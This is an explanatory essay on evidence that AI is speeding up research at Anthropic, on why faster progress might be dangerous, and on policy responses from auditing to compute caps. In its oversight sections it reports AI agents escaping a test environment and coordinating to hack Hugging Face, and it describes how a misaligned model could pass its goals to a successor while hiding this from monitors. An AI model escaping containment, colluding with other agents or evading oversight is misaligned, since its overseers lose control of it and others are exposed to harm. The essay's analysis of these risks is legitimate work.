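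Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what a fourfold gain would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and trading them for technical staff who could work four hours for every hour they work now, without tiring. The speed-up would have to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely.

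In May, before the October polls, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence. METR objected to the sample size, the granularity of the questions and the framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also called the October polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not equal the whole company's.

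Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to avoid self-reports by using the amount of merged code. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, and applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This result depends heavily on the assumption about quality and conciseness. When code takes less effort to write, engineers also write code that they would earlier have thought not worth the trouble, and AI systems may use more lines for the same job. Kwa presents the result as his own opinion and notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

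Estimates of the productivity gain at one company therefore range from just over 2 times to about 12 times. Under the earlier example's assumptions, even a real twelvefold gain would make models improve only about 1.6 times as fast, so productivity figures cannot establish how much the pace of progress has changed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest outside evidence on the pace itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. For eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined, among other things:

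- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- the compute that went into training
- the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and later training
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- spending on AI agents, and the amount of code that teams produced
- internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously.

In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR depends on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work.

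METR measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and new models soon score close to 100 per cent on any single benchmark, so Epoch's index combines many of them. Epoch uses the results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, and puts all the models on one scale. Anthropic's version, called AECI, uses mostly private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

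METR estimates that AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company thus made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. Anthropic had already given a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company has not released, three of which finished training between July and October. The finding depends heavily on these unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that with public models alone, one can still argue that the rate never changed apart from a single jump with Mythos.

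Based on benchmark scores and other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They called this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR notes that a marked acceleration would itself be surprising because, as the worked example explains, returns diminish, progress depends on growing compute, and other inputs would have to grow remarkably to make up for that.

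METR also tried to work out the cause. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Interviews and surveys were hard to interpret but consistent with AI having doubled the pace. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and AI's contribution has grown since. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If that means 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

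AI mainly assists people in this research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, data or compute (for training or experiments) would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

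The public version of Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company exceeded two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording was accurate but misleading about how close the speed-up was to two. This mattered because Anthropic had tied a safety threshold to the speed-up, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

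### How reliable the estimate is

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's estimate. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers in both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Other experts with the same access might therefore have reached a different estimate.

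Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

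His argument is a fair reason to keep methods secret but a weaker reason to withhold summary measures. Without those measures, readers have to rely on METR's independence. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. None of this shows that the estimate is too high or too low. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it had reasons to want a reputation for both rapid progress and caution.

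The benchmarks also favour tasks whose results are easy to verify. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than the ability to do open-ended work. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch's independent evaluations. METR lists the focus on verifiable tasks among the reasons its figure could be too high. It says the figure could also be too low, because AECI has at times understated the growth of real-world effects.

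The result also depends on what METR compares. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap: the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or these models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. The evidence for some speed-up is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for a doubling.

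Another objection is that AI companies' enormous and fast-growing spending on compute could explain faster progress without any help from AI systems doing research. Forecasting AI Futures raised this possibility for Mythos Preview, which belongs to a new tier of larger models, according to leaked information. If the jump came from an unusually large training run, later models might return to a slower pace. METR replies that training compute was already growing quickly before October 2025 and that its growth did not accelerate. Steady growth in training compute can sustain the old pace of progress but does not explain a faster one. This reply does not cover other uses of compute. Compute for experiments may have grown faster. Compute for running AI agents almost certainly contributed too, but it is part of using AI in research.

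### Evidence that shows no speed-up

Before November, the public data showed that progress had sped up in 2024 but not since. Epoch AI had found that the best score on its own index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete showed a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, in October of that year. Epoch links the acceleration to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Epoch's index then rose at a steady rate, and its August and September 2026 readings showed no recent speed-up.

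Progress can speed up for reasons other than automation. In 2024, progress on the index nearly doubled in speed while AI did very little of the research, apparently because developers had found a better way to train models. Something similar could have happened at Anthropic in late 2025, and METR itself thinks causes other than automation played a large role then.

However, the straight line since 2024 does not refute METR, because Epoch tracks the best released model from any developer, whereas METR looked at one company and included models nobody outside it had seen. METR's newest data also come from training runs that ended after Epoch's readings. An acceleration that begins inside one company would take months to appear in a public index, and might never appear if the company did not release its best models.

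Ramez Naam's September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argued that no explosion was visible in public evidence of this sort, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Naam and METR do not necessarily disagree about whether there is an "explosion", because a company that makes two years of progress in one has sped up a great deal without compressing years into months.

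Kirgis and colleagues tested AI as a researcher more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July. They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result supports the view that research taste is harder to automate than coding. It also fits METR's finding that the gains at Anthropic come from AI assisting people, since an agent that cannot produce an acceptable paper alone may still save researchers a great deal of time.

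Even a confirmed doubling would not show whether the feedback loop can sustain itself, a question Cunningham and colleagues examine in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A company could adopt AI assistants, double its pace and stay there. One year of data from one company cannot distinguish that outcome from a loop that keeps accelerating. METR considers further acceleration a significant risk because it saw no strong diminishing returns, but it warns that it may have missed important bottlenecks.

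### When full automation might come

The shortest forecasts come from extrapolating the recent trend. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. OpenAI has set a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

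Such extrapolations depend heavily on the choice of curve. The share of work that Claude leads rose from about 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. A straight line through those two points reaches 100 per cent in early 2028. An S-shaped curve, which often describes how a new technology spreads, passes 90 per cent in February 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the remaining tasks are the hardest. Even if Claude led all of the work, people would still be supervising it, because "leads" is the level below full autonomy. No part of Anthropic's research had reached full autonomy in August.

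In May 2026 Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's co-founders, put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May, and their median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform very strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is a much higher bar than automating AI research, which partly explains why the two forecasts differ.

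If METR's estimate is right, recent forecasts of the speed-up were too low. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Automation could be near enough to matter for decisions now even if the earliest predicted dates are wrong. A one-in-three chance of automation within two or three years would be enough to matter to a government that needs about that long to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. Even a median date of 2050 is compatible with a real chance that automation arrives much earlier.

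## Why faster progress might be dangerous

Faster progress in AI does not have to harm anyone. Anthropic's models may have improved at twice their earlier rate for a year without causing a catastrophe. The case for a response therefore has to explain how rapid improvement could lead to serious harm. One way is that governments and the public could have less time to react to each new capability. Another is that humans could lose oversight, because a company that hands its research to AI systems also gives up the work in which its staff would notice a fault.

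Faster progress and the loss of human involvement in research can each occur without the other. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up although AI could not yet handle the most important parts of model training alone. A company could also automate all its research without its models improving any faster than they do today, if new ideas became harder to find quickly enough. Outsiders would then see no change in pace, but there might be nobody at the company who understood how its newest model was developed. The two problems also call for different remedies. Slowing progress gives society time but does not put people back into the research. Requiring people to approve each new line of research keeps them involved, though it may hardly affect the pace.

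### What speed does on its own

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

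Faster progress might be dangerous because AI speeds up some kinds of work far more than others, and people would still need about as long as before to deliberate, hold elections and pass laws. If everything sped up equally, including human thought, the same events would just happen sooner. Forethought compares the uneven speedup to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

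Forethought expects the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years, though it does not claim that progress at this speed would be worse overall than ordinary progress. Part of the rise comes from having more inventions each year. If a century of inventions arrives in a decade, the yearly risk goes up about tenfold even if each invention is no more dangerous than before. Speed raises the risk per invention only if people handle each one worse because they have less time.

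In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the blogger Noah Smith writes that it isn't obvious why an intelligence explosion would be more dangerous than the rapid progress already under way. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that human mathematicians had been unable to solve, and nobody calls that an explosion.

Faster progress can be dangerous without being explosive. Suppose a dangerous capability is three years away at today's pace, and the defence against it takes three years to build. If work on the defence starts now, both arrive together. If AI progress doubles in speed but work on the defence does not speed up, society is exposed for a year and a half. If AI progress is ten times as fast, society is exposed for about two years and eight months. In this invented case, a doubling produces more than half the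 exposure that a tenfold speedup does.

### Attack and defence

Society will stay exposed for longer if AI speeds up attack more than defence. Biology is the usual example of a field where this might happen. According to the Institute for Progress, current models can design working viral genomes, and they significantly outperform human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures.

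AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads unaided, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient, as Chan and colleagues point out. Even if AI cut the design of both to a day, the rest of the work on the vaccine could take months. The order in which capabilities arrive could make this worse, for example if a model that can help make a pathogen appears before its developer has good safeguards against misuse.

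For this to end in disaster, someone who wants to cause mass harm has to get hold of a capable model and get past its safeguards. The model's help also has to make up for whatever the attacker lacks, and the attacker still has to do difficult laboratory work. Finally, the defence has to depend on steps that AI cannot speed up. Governments can reduce that dependence by taking those steps early. Forethought suggests stockpiling protective equipment, installing a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs indoors, and building systems to detect new pathogens. None of these measures requires knowing in advance which pathogen is coming.

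Cybersecurity is more evenly balanced, because attackers and defenders both work mainly with software. An AI system that finds a flaw in a program may also be able to write the fix, so Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace. They add that human organisations may still slow defenders down, since somebody has to test the fix and install it on every affected machine.

In October 2026, a leak revealed a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large part of the web, a day before the fix was available. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #191*, expected that many small websites would never recover. The harm to those websites would be the same whether a person or an AI system found the flaw, but AI could make such discoveries much more frequent. Large companies with security teams might then become safer, while small organisations that rarely update their software become easier targets.

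### AI systems that build their successors

Loss of oversight could also let misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, go undetected. Developers look for misalignment by testing models and watching what they do, and they try to correct it with further training. Automated research could gradually weaken these checks. As AI takes over the experiments, staff see fewer of the intermediate results and may eventually lose the expertise to recognise a faulty one. They then have to rely on other AI systems to check the work, which Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do reliably. A misaligned system that prepared training data or wrote tests for its successor could pass on its goals unnoticed.

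The fault could also come from outside the company. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI research agents have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took control of one could subtly influence the systems the company builds later.

Some evidence suggests that oversight is already weak. The OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment in July 2026 were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. These cases show that unwanted behaviour survives today's training and that developers cannot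 count on containing it, but not that any model has tried to shape its successor.

A lasting loss of control would require a model to have unwanted goals that persist from one task to the next, enough influence over the next model's training to pass them on, and the ability to hide this from staff and monitoring systems. Chan and colleagues consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction possible, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely these conditions are. Slower progress would give staff more time to study each model before it started work on the next, but it would not remove the danger.

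Automation might also improve oversight, because AI can do safety research. Dean Ball makes this argument in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), which distinguishes using AI as a research tool from AI that plans and builds its own successor. He points out that every frontier AI company already relies on AI to monitor agents, strengthen its security and study how models work internally. He thinks making AI safe would be far harder without that help, and perhaps impossible. There is early evidence for his view. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement on one open problem in AI safety, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

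That problem had a measurable score, but much of safety research does not. A computer can check whether a training program runs faster more easily than whether a model behaves well only because it is being tested. Automation may therefore speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and competition also gives companies a reason to put their compute into capabilities. Smith thinks safety research would fall behind immediately in a true intelligence explosion, and that if it did catch up, the superintelligent AI would be doing the research and would in effect decide its own alignment. His objection is weaker if the pace only doubles, because people could still check much of the work.

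### A small lead that grows

Faster progress could also concentrate power. Suppose two rivals follow the same path six months apart, and the capability of their AI systems, on some suitable measure, doubles every year. The leader's systems are then about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If progress becomes ten times as fast for both, capability doubles five times in six months, and the leader's systems are 32 times as capable. The follower still reaches every stage six months later, but the leader could do a great deal in the meantime.

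If the leader is a company, it might keep its best models for itself. The Institute for Progress writes that a widening gap between a company's internal models and its public ones could give the company great economic power or an advantage in hacking and persuasion, though the think tank calls these risks speculative. Chan and colleagues write that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

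The balance of power within a country could change as well. Forethought observes that even dictators need people to run the state and put down uprisings, and that these people can abandon them. A ruler with an automated army and civil service would need far fewer supporters. The ruler would need AI systems that reliably obeyed whoever controlled them, but not a lead over other countries. Making AI more obedient could therefore increase this danger, even though it reduces the danger from misaligned systems.

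Fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead could cause a war even if nobody gains one. Forethought gives the example of an effective missile defence. A nuclear-armed state that had one could attack without fearing retaliation, so a power that expected its rival to develop one might feel pressure to strike first. This could happen even if the rival had no plans to attack, and even if the defence might never have worked.

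AI can give a decisive lead only if its capabilities turn into economic or military strength before others catch up, and if rivals cannot copy or steal the technology. The second condition does not currently hold. In a May 2026 analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, Edwards and Emberson found openly available models only four months behind the best closed ones. If capabilities keep spreading this fast, checks on power might survive. Advances that favour defence could even make relations between states more stable.

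The four-month gap is less reassuring if progress speeds up. At ten times today's pace, four months would contain more than three years of progress at today's rate. The comparison also leaves out models that companies have not released. The spread of capabilities has a drawback too, because someone who wants to make a virus can download the same models as everyone else. Policies that limit who holds dangerous models reduce the danger from terrorists but increase the danger from those who hold them.

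### Narrow abilities and slow laboratories

The harm might also arrive slowly enough to manage. AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so in general, and Chan and colleagues accept that this would give society more time to respond. But cybersecurity is one of the dangerous fields, so although uneven progress would help by spreading the dangers out over time, it might not delay the first of them.

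Even AI that surpassed people at everything would have to wait for experiments to finish, suppliers to produce special materials and regulators to give approval. Forethought agrees that these delays would slow technological progress, but still considers a century's worth of progress within a decade more likely than not. It reasons that some fields depend mainly on reasoning and simulation, that an abundance of researchers could design much better experiments, and that investors would have strong reasons to build more laboratories. No economy has ever experienced these conditions, so the historical record cannot settle whether Forethought is right.

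Such delays protect people from some harms much better than from others. A weapon that requires new factories would take time to build in large numbers, but a cyberattack or an AI system that escapes its developer's control requires no new factories. The delays also hold up vaccines and other physical defences.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build a broader theory on these delays in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because people first have to turn new capabilities into products, adopt them and reorganise their work around them.

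Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners at first simply replaced their steam engines with electric ones and gained little. The large gains came once they had rearranged whole factories around the assembly line. Narayanan said this took 40 years in his July 2026 talk to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* AI offers more recent examples. Prospect magazine reports the pair's findings that hospital systems for predicting sepsis often failed in real use, and that self-driving cars took far longer than expected because of the many unusual situations on the road.

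Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and risks arise when people use AI, so society has many opportunities to influence both and need not worry so much about how fast capabilities develop. They therefore favour policies that build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over limits on development. For instance, better network security helps against human hackers as well as AI, and it remains useful even if an intelligence explosion never happens.

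However, the examples of slow adoption come from organisations that want useful and dependable AI. A hospital needs a system that works for almost every patient and fits its procedures, whereas an attacker has no organisation to reform and can fail many times before succeeding once. Developing AI and using it also become harder to separate when a company uses a model in its own research, because the model can then do harm before any customer, hospital or regulator has seen it.

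Narayanan now makes an exception for such research. In 2025 the pair held that self-improvement would not break the usual pattern. In a July 2026 talk, however, he said their framework holds unless and until there is some discontinuity, "such as through recursive self-improvement". In a post that September, he called the human bottleneck in research essential to staying in control. He thinks control could fail if AI did all the research without people, and that such closed-loop research is a better target for regulation than how much compute a company uses. He still sees no sign that an intelligence explosion is close. In the same post he welcomed OpenAI's statement that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". Ball also supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. The danger of losing oversight is thus much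 more widely accepted than the danger of speed.

The disagreement about speed depends largely on how long resilience takes to build. Chan and colleagues argue that many protections, whether laws, institutions or physical defences, take years to build, so a government that waited for dangerous capabilities to appear before starting would finish too late. If they are right, a policy of resilience does depend on the pace of progress. This is a good reason to start building defences now, but it supports limits on development only where the defences cannot be ready in time, which is more likely in biology than in most other fields.

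### What faster progress would bring forward

Many dangerous capabilities are also valuable. Ball notes that AI that can design dangerous chemicals might also find new materials and better industrial processes, and that skill in synthetic biology is essential to the medical advances he thinks are achievable soon. When an AI system discovers a flaw in software, the flaw was already there, and a hostile government may already have known about it.

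According to Chan and colleagues, an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures, and possibly the ability to manufacture objects atom by atom, by years or decades. Forethought adds much longer healthy lives, material abundance for everyone and better tools for governments to cooperate. Most of this might come eventually at today's pace, so the gain is mainly that it would come sooner, which matters most to people who would otherwise die before a cure for their disease arrived.

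The benefits of faster progress face the same obstacles as many of the harms. A new drug has to go through trials on human patients, however quickly AI designed it. Anyone who relies on slow laboratories and regulators to contain the danger should therefore expect cures to come slowly too. If AI does deliver a century of medical progress in a decade, new weapons would probably arrive at a similar pace. Some of the harm, such as the release of an engineered virus, would be impossible to undo.

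## What a response could consist of, and what it would cost

Slowing AI research would delay new medicines as well as new weapons, so a response has to do enough good to justify the delays it causes. A law requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does would hardly slow anyone down, while a ban on large training runs would stop most new AI capabilities from appearing. People who argue for or against "a response" may mean either of these, and the evidence they should ask for depends on which one they mean.

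The table lists six kinds of measure, from the mildest to the most severe. The entries describe a typical design, and individual proposals differ.

| Measure | Who acts | What it restricts | Check on compliance | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and embedded auditors | Companies, voluntarily or under a law | Secrecy, but not research | Auditors compare reports with internal records | Nothing need end it |
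| Stronger security and human sign-off | Companies, to a standard set by government | Where AI research agents run and what they can start without approval | Inspections, attempted break-ins, approval records | Better monitoring makes it unnecessary |
| Moving compute and staff to safety, defence and products | Companies, with government incentives | The riskiest automated research | Records of computing use and staffing | Safety work catches up |
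| A limit on capability growth per period | A regulator | How fast models improve, or how soon a new model may work on its successor | Tests of unreleased models, usage logs | The regulator relaxes it as safeguards improve |
| A cap or tax on compute for internal research | A legislature and a regulator | The computing a company puts into research each year | Usage records, compared with the hardware a company owns | The cap rises, or the tax falls |
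| A halt | Several governments together | Large training runs and research towards more capable general models | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence agencies | Governments agree that development is safe |

### Auditors, security and human approval

Chan and colleagues want companies to send governments and auditors standard reports on how much of their research AI does, how fast their software improves and how they decide to give AI systems a larger role. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies. Nuclear power stations and banks in the United States already work under this kind of supervision.

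Dario Amodei made embedded auditors the start of a larger plan. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. AI's growing ability to build its successors had convinced him, as had the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

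1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

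Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, so an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic immediately promised the evaluators full access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. By December the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that neither company had kept that promise in full, partly because both had trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that a law could specify a risk report that an uncooperative company would find hard to game. Even perfect reports would not slow the research. They would mainly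 help a government decide whether it needs a stronger measure.

Better security costs more. According to the Institute for Progress, well-resourced state-backed hackers can already steal a model's weights, the adjustable values that make it work. A thief who took a model capable of automated research could use it to train other models. The think tank cites a RAND estimate that a data centre secure enough to prevent such theft would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million at a larger scale. Chan and colleagues also suggest running some automated research on networks with no outside connection, to keep AI systems from escaping and outsiders from getting in.

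Requiring human sign-off would cause little delay while AI agents propose a few large experiments a week. If they came to propose thousands, the company would have to limit its research to the pace of its reviewers or let them approve work they had not properly examined. If it chose the second, the rule would no longer protect anyone.

### Pacing as a change in what companies work on

The Institute for Progress has proposed a more precise meaning for pacing. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them after careful analysis. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff away from that research and into one of two uses:

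- spreading existing AI capabilities, by running models for customers and developing new applications
- research that makes further automation safer, either by improving the models or by making society more resilient.

Under this definition, the think tank says, paced research might still improve AI much faster than today, and innovation as a whole need not slow down. Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, similarly wrote that he and most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (post reproduced in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

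The claim is coherent because the slowdown is relative to what automation would otherwise do. If full automation would make progress ten times as fast as today, holding it to three times today's pace would still be a large slowdown. But this might not make society much safer. In the earlier example, where a dangerous capability and a defence are each three years away, a tenfold speed-up left society exposed for about two years and eight months. A threefold speed-up would still leave it exposed for two years. If the staff and compute that the company moved also cut the work on the defence from three years to two, the exposure would fall to one year, so the extra work on defence would do more good than the slower pace.

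The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing differently, as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. A company could meet the Institute for Progress's definition by moving staff to safety research, yet reach a dangerous capability level almost as soon as before. People who support pacing may therefore disagree about whether a particular policy achieves it.

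### Speed limits

At the end of November Amodei proposed principles for a law, including risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. A regulator could extend the wait, which Amodei compares to a control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. NTV's *Yapay zeka'da "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) adds that safety work would be exempt, and that Anthropic has begun a voluntary trial of a 14-day wait.

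A waiting period slows a fast feedback loop much more than a slow one. Suppose each model has to finish its wait before it can help train the next. If training takes 90 days, a company can complete about four generations a year without a wait and two with a 90-day wait. If automation cut training time to a week, the company could complete 52 generations a year without a wait, 17 with a 14-day wait, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. The rule would thus set a minimum length for each turn of the loop, and Toby Ord expects growth to stay finite under that condition.

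The wait does not limit how much each generation improves, and older models could keep working on the next generation during it. The wait would also be hard to apply to a company that updated one model continuously, because no new model would be finished. A regulator could avoid these gaps by limiting capability growth directly, and Chan and colleagues suggest considering a maximum increase within a given period. But this needs an agreed measure of capability, and METR's estimates of the speed-up at a single company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method.

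Amodei's remaining principle makes growth in capabilities depend on safety rather than on a schedule. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), authorities could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A company with good safeguards would lose little under this rule. But somebody would have to judge when safeguards were good enough, and experts disagree about how to do that.

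### A cap and a tax on research compute

Felipe Calero, who blogs as felipecalerof, proposes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* to control an input that companies already track closely. He is uncertain whether a slowdown is or will ever be desirable. If it is, he would restrict the compute that companies use for research and development, because most improvements in AI software come from there. Final training runs account for only about a tenth of this compute, according to an estimate for one company in one year. His scheme has four parts:

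- a hard cap on the total compute each company may use for research and development in a year
- a tax on research compute below the cap, which rises with the amount used and exempts small developers
- a separate cap on any single training run, so that a company cannot put its whole allowance into one enormous model
- a higher research cap for companies that show, in a safety case approved by the authorities, that they can manage faster growth.

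The cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a misaligned model that escapes control, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually, such as social disruption. Companies can pay the tax to continue the most valuable research, whereas companies at a cap cannot buy more compute for any purpose.

Calero prefers this to a short pause because of what he calls an overhang. During a six-month ban on large training runs, chips would keep getting cheaper and researchers would keep finding better methods. When the ban ended, companies could immediately train much stronger models, and progress would temporarily be faster than without a ban. An early pause might therefore add no time just before dangerous capabilities arrive, when preparation is most useful. He wants restrictions that start before this period, last through it and still let capabilities rise slowly. A central body would adjust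 them, or they could tighten automatically at set thresholds.

A cap would slow a software feedback loop but might not stop it from accelerating. In the simple model, if doubling research labour doubles the speed of progress, halving a company's research compute doubles the time each step takes. But the returns to research effort stay the same, so if they are above 1, each step is still shorter than the one before. To hold progress at a steady rate, the regulator would have to keep lowering the cap as software improved, whereas Calero suggests caps that rise over time. A cap would work much better if useful experiments need more compute as frontier models grow, but whether they do is an open question.

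Companies could also evade a cap on research compute by recording research as customer use or dividing themselves into several firms. Calero suggests subtracting the compute that serves customers from a company's total compute and comparing the result with the research it declares, but this fails if the company has mislabelled the work. A cap on each company would also hold back only the leaders, so the others would catch up.

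### An international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team has drafted a much more severe response. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would postpone AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, potentially for decades. It would impose these rules:

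- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its R1 model.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
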